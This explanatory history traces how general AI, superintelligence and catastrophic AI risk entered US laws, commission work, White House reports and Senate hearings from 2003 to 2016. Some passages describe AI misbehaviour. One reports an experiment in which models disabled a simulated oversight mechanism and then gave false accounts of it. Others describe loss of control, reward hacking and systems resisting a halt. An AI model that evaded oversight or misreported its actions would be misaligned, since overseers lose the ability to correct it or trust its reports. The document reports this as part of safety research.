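# How the Concept of General AI Entered US Government Documents and Hearings

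## What general AI means and where government records its ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is an AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say their goal is to build it. The idea of machines that match or outdo the human mind entered US federal law in 2003, through a clause in a nanotechnology statute. Since then, witnesses have described it to Senate committees, a national commission has considered it, and Congress has included it in defence policy law. In September 2026 the White House ordered agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". People often meant different things by these terms, and the documents range in legal force from one witness's opinion to binding law.

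### Narrow, general, transformative and superintelligent AI

Until a few years ago, nearly all working AI was narrow, meaning that its builders made it for one task, such as translating text or recognising faces. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, for example, beat the human world champion at the board game Go in 2017 but could do nothing else. Narrow systems can be very strong and still fail in odd ways. In his *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Stuart Russell described research from his group at Berkeley on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style that a human opponent would handle easily.

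Today's chatbots are no longer narrow in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them general-purpose AI because one system can write prose, produce code and operate a computer. The most capable of these models at any given time are commonly called frontier AI. General AI requires both this breadth and human-level skill across it.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is mainly about the military consequences of "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build products molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Gubrud thought that nuclear weapons had forced a stalemate on the great powers and that self-copying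 factories would break it. If factories doubled every few minutes, a country that started one doubling late would face a force twice the size of its own, so each side would feel pressure to start first. He argued that advanced AI could produce much the same danger even if assemblers never worked, because the number of available workers would no longer limit arms production.

Gubrud therefore defined general AI as systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it and take a person's place in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples of such work were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. A single system that could do all of these would be a general AI, whether or not it was conscious. He also expected such machines to surpass human ability almost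 immediately, since they would not tire and their owners could copy them instead of schooling each one for twenty years.

Gubrud's paper seems to have attracted little notice among AI researchers, who arrived at the same phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite, but the philosopher John Searle had given "strong AI" another meaning, to do with whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007.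 He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title, though the two men worked near each other in Maryland. He also has reservations about the term, pointing out that no real system will ever be totally general.

Transformative AI is a newer term and sets aside the comparison with a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system can satisfy in any of these ways:

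- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the driver, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon might be.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a looser category than AGI, one that could include systems lacking many ordinary human abilities. For example, an AI system might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up research as much as the Industrial Revolution sped up technology. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and used the estimate to justify making AI risk a major priority for grants. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress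 how large a change it had in mind, since other people use "transformative" for much smaller ones. Federal officials who call AI transformative may mean only that it will matter a lot.

Superintelligence goes further than general AI. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect far better than people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". A system would qualify if it outdid every physicist at physics, every general at planning a war, and the experts in nearly every other field. AlphaGo does not qualify because it exceeded humans only at Go. Any superintelligent system would also be general AI and very probably transformative AI, but general or transformative AI need not be superintelligent. An argument about one of the three may fail for the others.

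The term AGI has no settled meaning. METR's *AGI* (2025), an overview from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires autonomous systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work. Others set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer a five-level scale from "emerging" to "superhuman", and placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level. METR defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months, so a product could earn $100 billion in profits without qualifying.

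In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found people no closer to agreeing on what AGI means. Some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it unmeasurable, and some critics suspect that companies like it because a vague goal is easy to hype. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for military readers from Marine Corps University Press, adds to the confusion by treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. The forecast "AGI is near" can therefore be fairly modest or enormous, depending on what the speaker means by AGI.

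### Catastrophe, extinction, misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a national or global scale, such as mass casualties. Existential risk is the extreme case. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years because humanity could recover from either, however horrible, though an empire that could never fall might well count.

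Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom in a law of December 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The law limits the term to the potential for human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. An empire that never falls would therefore be an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, but at most a catastrophic one under the law.

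Harm on this scale could result from misuse, when a person deliberately uses AI to hurt others, for instance by making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Harm on this scale could also result from loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passive loss of control, in which people gradually cede control, and active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine control measures to pursue their own goals.

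Researchers have produced small versions of the active form in the laboratory. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. The Singapore document classes such findings as evidence about component abilities, which is weaker than evidence that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

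Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since someone might deliberately build or release a system that escapes oversight, but they call for different policies. A government worried about misuse can restrict access to models, chips or pathogens. Those restrictions do much less if the trusted developer's own system is the problem. In that case, the natural remedies are testing and limits on what the developer may train or deploy. Neither danger strictly depends on general AI, so an official who warns of catastrophic misuse may not believe that AGI is possible. Officials can also look forward to AGI without expecting a catastrophe.

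### The federal documents and their force

Ideas about AI reach the federal record through documents of very unequal weight.

| Document | Who produces it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A witness before a committee | No one |
| Member's statement | A senator or representative, in a hearing or on the floor | No one |
| Bill | One or more members | No one, unless it becomes law |
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Whoever its commands cover |
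| Commission report | A temporary body that Congress creates | No one |
| Agency or Government Accountability Office report | An executive agency, or Congress's own auditors | No one, though a statute may require the report itself |
| Executive order | The President | Mainly federal officials and agencies |
| Presidential memorandum | The President | Mainly federal officials and agencies |

Testimony has little legal force, but it is valuable historical evidence. Committees publish a hearing record, which contains the transcript, the written testimony and any later answers to members' questions, so readers can establish who told which lawmakers about general AI, and when. A member's own statement also shows that someone who votes on legislation has encountered the idea.

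Commissions are a little closer to lawmaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) identifies more than 170 since 1989. Most study a policy problem, report and dissolve. Their recommendations take effect only if Congress or the executive branch acts on them. Supporters value commissions for their expertise and the attention they can draw to a neglected subject, while critics say they are expensive and that decision-makers mostly ignore them. A commission's report on AGI is good evidence that a group of prominent people took the idea seriously, but not that the government did.

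An executive order can have the force of law if the President is using a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Without such a power, an order cannot create new duties for an AI company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), orders typically tell officials how to run their agencies, and they affect private citizens when those officials change how they carry out the law. Orders usually have no expiry date, but a later President can generally revoke them, so they are a quick but fragile way to set AI policy.

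Presidential memoranda can serve the same purpose as executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* treats the distinction as one of form more than substance, since the technical difference is that orders must be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Richards notes exceptions, including orders that affect only federal agencies. Whether a President chose an order or a memorandum therefore matters less than what the text told officials to do.

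### One word in testimony and in a statute

In his July 2023 testimony to senators, Russell, a leading AI scientist, wrote that achieving AGI would bring potentially catastrophic risks to humanity, "up to and including human extinction", because nobody yet knows how to keep AGI systems under control. He urged Congress to set basic safety requirements and to have violators' systems removed from the market.

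Seven months earlier, Congress had used the word "extinction" in its 2022 law's definition of existential risk. The law instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to "coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk" with officials from across the government, including the FBI, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary had one year to send a report to four congressional committees, and must send another every ten years. The department carried out the work, and Pielke reviewed the first published assessment in *Global Existential Risks*.

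The statute's reach was still modest. Its definitions do not mention AI, which it covers only under threats from "emerging technologies", and it imposes duties on federal officials but none on companies. Besides the assessment and the report, the officials must add to the federal operational plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, and test it in an exercise. Statutes also contain provisions that impose no duties, such as findings and expressions of the "sense of Congress", so a mention of AGI in a law may carry no more obligation than a mention in a speech. The verb is usually the best guide, since "shall" imposes a duty and "may" only gives permission.

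Three questions therefore apply to every document in the record: who brought the idea in, how they defined it, and what it obliged anyone to do. For the 2022 law, the second and third have clear answers, but the first is harder to answer. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the legislation, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* welcomed it. The printed Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), shows that the committee struck out the original definitions section. The final text became law as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Finding out who persuaded the sponsors requires hearing records, lobbying disclosures and whatever advocates were publishing at the time.

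## 2003 to 2015: superhuman AI in a nanotechnology law

Congress wrote superhuman AI into a statute largely because of Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the House Science Committee. In the spring of 2003 the committee was working on a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Sherman thought the field might eventually produce minds that could rival or replace human minds. He wanted the bill to mention this possibility and reserve money for studying such questions. The committee accepted the wording but refused to reserve the money.

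### Fears of self-replicating machines

In 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. That April Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines posed a new kind of danger because they might copy themselves, and that scientists should give up the riskiest research. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny robots that breed and hunt living things, brought the worry to a much larger audience.

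People who wanted federal money for nanotechnology found all this awkward. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the Science Committee and sponsored the bill, held a hearing on 9 April 2003 to air the concerns before his members voted. Semiconductor Digest (2003) reported that Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, dismissed *Prey* as fiction but feared the "public relations nightmare" it could cause. The futurist Ray Kurzweil opposed giving up the research because he thought a broad ban would drive it underground.

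At the hearing, Sherman asked how long it would be until artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence. The witnesses' answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, or between 2028 and 2048, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, hoped it would never happen. Kurzweil stressed that the goal was to enhance human performance, not to create a successor species. Members of Congress thus heard a forecast of superhuman AI in 2003, but the answers are weak evidence about AI itself because Kurzweil was the only one of the four witnesses who had worked in the field.

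### Sherman's amendments

The committee debated the bill on 1 May and adopted Sherman's amendment on "nonhuman intelligence". The bill already called for research on societal and ethical concerns, and Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) said the amendment clarified that these included the possible development of such intelligence. The committee also adopted an amendment from Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, that required annual reports on what agencies were doing about societal and ethical concerns.

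Sherman and Bell asked the committee to reserve 5 percent of nanotechnology research funds for studying societal and ethical implications, but members voted the proposal down after arguing over whether Congress should fix an amount at all. Colvin had suggested the figure at the April hearing, and Kurzweil had supported it. The Human Genome Project had set aside the same share. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been about $118 million. Some members were hostile to any such research. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had asked in April whether he was the only person in the room sceptical of the social sciences.

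Sherman called the vote shortsighted in The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, and within a decade both the United States and the Soviet Union had them. Sherman wanted scientists to give more warning this time. He suggested that one of humanity's last significant choices might be whether a genetically engineered organism or a computer-like entity would replace humans as the dominant species. He was less sure about the computer, because nobody knew whether engineers could build one that was "self-aware and ambitious", while genetic engineers start with living material that already has those traits.

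Sherman made a similar case when the full House debated the bill on 7 May. He distinguished "wet" nanotechnology, meaning genetic engineering, from "dry" nanotechnology, meaning computer engineering (Congressional Record, 2003). He said either one might create intelligence that would protect humanity, compete with it, or regard people as pets. He did not expect Congress to face these questions that decade, but he thought it would take more than a decade to work out how to deal with them.

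Few colleagues took up the point. Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, said some concerns seemed "more in the realm of science fiction" and turned to the health effects of tiny particles. He warned that public distrust had already damaged nuclear power and genetically modified food. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), from the American Institute of Physics, reported that the floor debate had centred on societal impacts, but the amendments offered that day dealt with matters such as toxicity, energy and public involvement.

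### What the clause required

The Senate passed the final version of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 18 November, the House followed two days later, and President Bush signed it on 3 December as Public Law 108-153. The Act requires the President to run a National Nanotechnology Program, whose activities "shall include" ensuring that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". Its two examples of such concerns are the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

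The version of Sherman's phrase that reached the House floor in May referred to "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence", which could have covered an engineered animal or a machine less intelligent than a person. The enacted wording covers only AI beyond the human level. It is unclear who rewrote it. The change brought the wording closer to what people now call superintelligence, but it dropped the engineered organisms that Sherman had found at least as worrying.

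Congress did not define the new phrase. The Act's definitions section defines six terms, including "nanotechnology" and "Advisory Panel", but not "artificial intelligence" or "human capacity". Given what Sherman had said, and the pairing with human intelligence, Congress presumably meant AI that exceeds people in general. Read literally, the clause could also apply to narrow systems, such as a pocket calculator, which exceeds human capacity at arithmetic, or IBM's chess computer, which had beaten the world champion in 1997.

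The Act also set out how the programme must take account of societal concerns. Officials had to:

- set up a research programme to identify the concerns, and spread its results widely;
- require the programme's new interdisciplinary research centres to include work on them;
- combine this research with technical research "insofar as possible";
- hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

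Winner had proposed citizens' panels in April, when Rohrabacher objected that they would give a forum to "the very nuts you are trying to overcome". The law mentioned the panels, a small gain for people who wanted outsiders involved.

None of these four duties mentions AI. An agency could satisfy most of them by funding studies of particle toxicity and holding a public meeting, without considering superhuman AI. Each year the programme had to tell Congress how much it was spending on societal concerns, but only as one total, so members could not see whether any of it went to AI. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008 and reserved no share of it for societal research.

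The clause is an early mention of superhuman AI in federal law, but the idea had probably reached the government before. The Defense Department had funded AI laboratories since the 1960s, when some leading researchers publicly predicted human-level machines within a generation. Earlier hearings and reports may well contain the same prediction.

### The study that left AI out

Another part of the Act came closer to demanding an answer. It ordered the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences that advises the government, to carry out a one-time study of responsible development. The council had to assess whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies, and Congress listed six subjects for it to cover:

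- self-replicating machines
- the release of such machines into nature
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the enhancement of human intelligence
- the use of nanotechnology in developing AI

The last item says nothing about exceeding human capacity, so it covered AI of any strength.

The National Research Council's committee knew what Congress had asked for, since its *Statement of Task* reproduces the whole list. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, was due by June 2005 and came out in 2006. Yet the report's chapter on responsible development does not mention artificial intelligence. The chapter is mostly about whether engineered particles harm workers, consumers and the environment, and its one recommendation is for more research on environmental, health and safety effects. The committee described ethical and societal concerns as "not a central issue for its deliberations". The chapter comes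 closest to Sherman's subject when it remarks that nanotechnology was converging with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, each with its own ethical issues.

The chapter omits encryption and self-replicating machines as well as AI. The committee seems to have chosen its topics based on the available evidence. Two research teams had found that carbon nanotubes had toxic effects in the lungs of mice and rats, and regulators had to decide whether existing chemical laws covered such materials. Nobody had comparable data on how nanotechnology might lead to superhuman AI.

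The committee held a two-day workshop in Washington in March 2005, but none of the talks was about AI, according to the proceedings that the National Research Council printed with the study. One session covered defensive technologies, human enhancement and ethics. George Khushf, a bioethicist at the University of South Carolina, described plans for fast connections between brains and machines and argued that ethicists should work alongside the researchers from the start. Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia spoke about the ethics of military nanotechnology.

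Stephen Harper of the chipmaker Intel told the workshop that Intel was already selling chips with transistors less than 100 nanometres wide, and that the Pentium 4 held 100 million of them. Smaller transistors are the most direct way nanoscale engineering has contributed to AI, because they provide the computing power that modern systems need. Harper's talk was about the unknown health risks of the carbon nanotubes that future chips might contain, and he did not discuss the connection to AI.

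The proceedings end with a reading list that includes Joy's essay, Crichton's novel and Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*. It also includes a paper on military nanotechnology co-written by Gubrud, the physicist who had defined general AI in 1997.

### Why the clause changed little

A shortage of money was probably not the main reason. By 2005 federal agencies were spending more than Sherman's 5 percent on societal questions, broadly defined, even though no law required it. Clayton Teague, director of the office that coordinated the programme, told the workshop that agencies had allocated $38.5 million to health, environmental and safety research and $42.6 million to ethical and legal issues and public communication. Together this was 8 percent of federal nanotechnology funds. Richard Denison of the campaign group Environmental Defense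 told the same workshop that risk research still needed at least $100 million a year, but he was concerned about toxic particles. The 5 percent proposal did not earmark anything for AI, so a fixed share might have paid for more of the same work.

The clause was also in the wrong programme. It applied to the use of nanotechnology in developing AI, and the people who ran the programme were mainly concerned with materials, medicine and electronics. An AI researcher who wrote better software had no reason to notice it. The Defense Department, then the second-largest federal funder of nanotechnology, had a separate budget that the Act did not authorise. The clause therefore had the least influence on military uses, which had concerned Gubrud most.

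Political pressure was weak too. Most supporters of societal research wanted to prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, so they concentrated on the risks they thought might cause one. Surveys presented at the workshop suggested that runaway machines were not one of those risks. Dietram Scheufele of the University of Wisconsin reported that the 706 people in a 2004 survey were most concerned about losing their privacy and least concerned about self-replicating robots. Without public alarm, a member of Congress had little to gain by asking why a study had skipped one item in a list of six. Sherman himself had told the House that the problem would not arrive that decade.

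Congress touched on related subjects a few more times. The Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy for both chambers, published a report on nanotechnology in 2007. In 2008 the House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Sherman chaired held a hearing on genetics and other ways of modifying human beings. Neither the report nor the hearing was mainly about AI.

The Act's spending authorisations ended with the 2008 budget year. Members introduced bills to renew and amend it in three of the four Congresses starting with the one then in session, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Another attempt in 2015 did not get past a subcommittee that year. Congress continued to fund the research, with about $1.5 billion in 2015. The clause on superhuman AI has no expiry date, so it was still law when the White House addressed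 general AI directly in 2016.

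## 2016 and 2017: the White House defines general AI and places it decades away

In 2016 the Obama administration defined general AI, forecast that it was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superhuman machines should have little effect on current policy. It still recommended long-term research and watching for warning signs. By the end of 2017 a Senate subcommittee, a panel of Pentagon advisers and the sponsors of a Senate bill had also addressed general AI, but none treated it as urgent.

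### Workshops and public comments

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President, led the work. In May 2016 it announced a series of public workshops on AI. That month the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across the government, set up a subcommittee on AI and machine learning. The subcommittee included twenty departments and agencies, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration. Its duties included watching for important milestones in AI.

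Between 24 May and 7 July the office held five workshops with universities and professional associations, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. Four dealt with law, social good, emerging topics, and the economy. The other, which Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, gave an overview talk on safety there and later referred senators to it in his written testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The testimony is mostly about cars, surgical assistants and weapons that might meet situations their designers had not foreseen, rather than about superhuman machines.

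The office also asked the public for written comments and received 161 responses by 22 July. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded group in California that studies how to control very advanced AI, submitted one and published extracts from others in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose passages about safety and the long term, so the extracts probably exaggerate how much the respondents thought about general AI.

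Andrew Critch of MIRI sent a response separate from the institute's main one. He argued that a general AI might find clever ways around the limits its designers had set, and that its builders therefore needed the habits of computer security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He thought machine learning researchers lacked these habits because in their field it is often quicker to build something and see what happens. He wanted them to develop a theory that could predict how a superintelligent machine would behave before anyone ran one, even as a test.

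Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, responded for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He proposed four research topics that he considered ready for funding:

- scalable oversight, which means keeping a system on its intended course when human feedback becomes rare;
- interruptibility, which means removing any incentive for a system to resist people who try to halt it;
- reward hacking, in which a system pursues its objective so literally that it does damage;
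- value learning, which means working out what people want from what they do, even when they act irrationally.

Some companies were sympathetic. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, wanted the government to fund research on systems that learn their users' values. Alex Kozak of X, Google's experimental arm, endorsed a similar list of problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

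Other respondents thought the worry was a distraction. Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that people who fear rogue AI wrongly assume machines can become sentient. His argument did not address Critch and Bostrom's concern that a system might pursue a badly chosen goal, which it could do without being conscious. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify.

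Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it. But he also called for urgent research to make AI safer, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Sceptics and people worried about superintelligence could therefore both support funding safety research, and the White House took roughly that position.

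### The definition and the forecast

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, defined general AI as "a notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person" across "the full range of cognitive tasks". The word "apparently" makes behaviour the test, whether or not the machine really thinks. Gubrud had also set consciousness aside in 1997, but he had defined general AI by the industrial and military jobs it could take over. The council's definition covers any mental task and leaves out physical work.

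The council saw "a broad chasm" between existing narrow AI and general AI. It adopted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve general AI "for at least decades". In the covering letter, John Holdren, the President's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036.

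The council had two main reasons for placing general AI decades away. Researchers had made little progress in decades of trying to reach it by broadening narrow systems, since each application seemed to need its own methods. They also had a long record of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years, but it took forty. The council warned against assuming that a machine that does one task very well will soon do everything else.

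The council's other evidence supported the same view less clearly. It cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half the AI researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with general AI being very unlikely before 2036. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but its own were equally so. It also cited a review of old technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This evidence gave the council good reason to doubt claims that general AI was near, but less reason to be confident that it was far off.

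### Why the council thought policy should not change

In a 2016 White House document, the council described the concern that an AI able to design better AI might start an "intelligence explosion", in which machines quickly far surpass people. In the worst case, people would lose control of their own destiny or become extinct. The council added that such rapid growth might be impossible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually even after it passed the human level.

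The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that working on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems would build the skills needed to handle worse problems later, and that the government could also fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want it to be "the main driver" of AI policy.

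President Obama expressed the same view in an interview with *Wired*. According to MIRI, he called general AI "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He also thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, which might happen in three decades, in five or never.

The argument that the policies would be the same works well for research and expertise, which are useful in either case, but less well for restrictions. Someone who expects general AI within fifteen years, and believes that nobody knows how to control it, may want the government to license developers or limit what they train, which good privacy rules would not do. The council did not have to face this conflict. Most people who commented on regulation opposed broad rules for AI research, and the council recommended adapting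 existing rules, such as those for vehicles and aircraft.

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who wrote *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), thought the council had understated AI's importance. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He compared it instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence.

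Hibbard argued that the mind has a physical basis, so engineers will eventually build brains as good as ours and then better ones. These would do every job more cheaply than people. Because companies could build artificial brains in any size, as they do with ships, rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. The most intelligent machines would talk in ways that ordinary people could not follow, which would shut those people out of important decisions. He also expected talking machines to become constant companions that could manipulate their users, including children learning to speak.

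This is compatible with the council's forecast, since Hibbard gave no date for human-level machines and the council never called them impossible. His objection is a stronger challenge to the claim that policy would be the same either way. The council recommended transparency for state and local AI systems that used federal money. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, including those that companies kept as trade secrets, and he wanted the government to search for powerful AI as it does for nuclear weapons. Such a policy would be hard to justify for a technology on the scale of the mobile phone.

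### Milestones and long-term research

The council recommended that its AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on progress, especially on milestones that might show general AI was approaching. During the workshops, officials had asked researchers what such milestones would look like, and the answers fell into three groups:

- One system handles a wide range of loosely structured tasks. An example is a household robot as capable as a person at all routine cleaning.
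- One method does the work of several. At the time, researchers used different methods for different applications.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem. The one they named most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

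Today's general-purpose chatbots can do everything in the translation example, so the researchers had identified a real signal. The council also wanted the government to monitor progress abroad, and asked companies to voluntarily tell officials if they expected to reach a milestone soon. It foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

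The council also recommended more basic and long-term AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on all unclassified AI work in 2015. The council argued mainly on economic grounds that private firms do too little basic research, because a company pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. More funding on these grounds might help people who were trying to make general AI safe, but it might equally speed up the development of general AI.

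Readers could find support for different positions in the document. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* highlighted the line about little impact on policy. MIRI called the outcome "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term challenges. MIRI also noted that the council had cited one of its papers, on errors in past AI predictions. The safety groups had not changed the government's priorities, but an official document now included their questions and recommended some of the research they wanted.

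The administration focused on jobs. In December 2016 it published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which named drivers and cashiers as workers whom automation was likely to displace. The report proposed education, retraining and help for people who lost their jobs. Donald Trump became President a month later.

### The Senate asks about Skynet

On 30 November 2016, between the two White House reports, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His office described it in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* as the first hearing that Congress had devoted solely to AI. (The 2003 hearing at which Sherman asked about superhuman AI was about nanotechnology.) The senior Democrat on the subcommittee was Gary Peters, who six years later co-sponsored the law on global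 catastrophic risk.

Cruz's opening statement covered economic growth, health care, self-driving cars, privacy and competition with China and Russia, but not general AI. He raised that later with a half-joking question, quoted in Route Fifty (2016): "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to compare building AI to "summoning the demon".

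Horvitz replied that Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with existing technology, but that it was worth working now on problems such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. His written testimony had listed the fear of self-modifying systems as a subject for research, along with attacks by hackers. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, compared existing systems to "idiot savants". The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reported that the witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat and that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. It described funding for basic research as the recurring theme. Moore's main worry was a shortage of trained people.

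Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, said more about general AI than the other witnesses. Musk, whose warning Cruz had just quoted, was OpenAI's co-chair. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman told senators, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." He meant something weaker by "general" than the White House did, so the two views did not directly conflict. His general systems would have many capabilities and could improvise when they ran into trouble, but they did not have to match a person at everything. When senators asked about general AI in the stronger sense, he thought it could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He considered it more important to answer the questions that people could already answer, since this would help with later ones such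 as job losses.

Brockman supported the White House's plan to track milestones and also urged the government to forecast progress. He wanted public contests to test the new multi-purpose systems, because existing tests used fixed sets of data and could not show how a system would act in the real world. He also suggested that OpenAI and other laboratories meet regularly with the government's AI subcommittee to learn what they should monitor. In 2016 OpenAI was asking for measurement and research money and did not propose any new rules for itself, though a company that wants officials to watch for general AI may also hope to influence how they respond to it.

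### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

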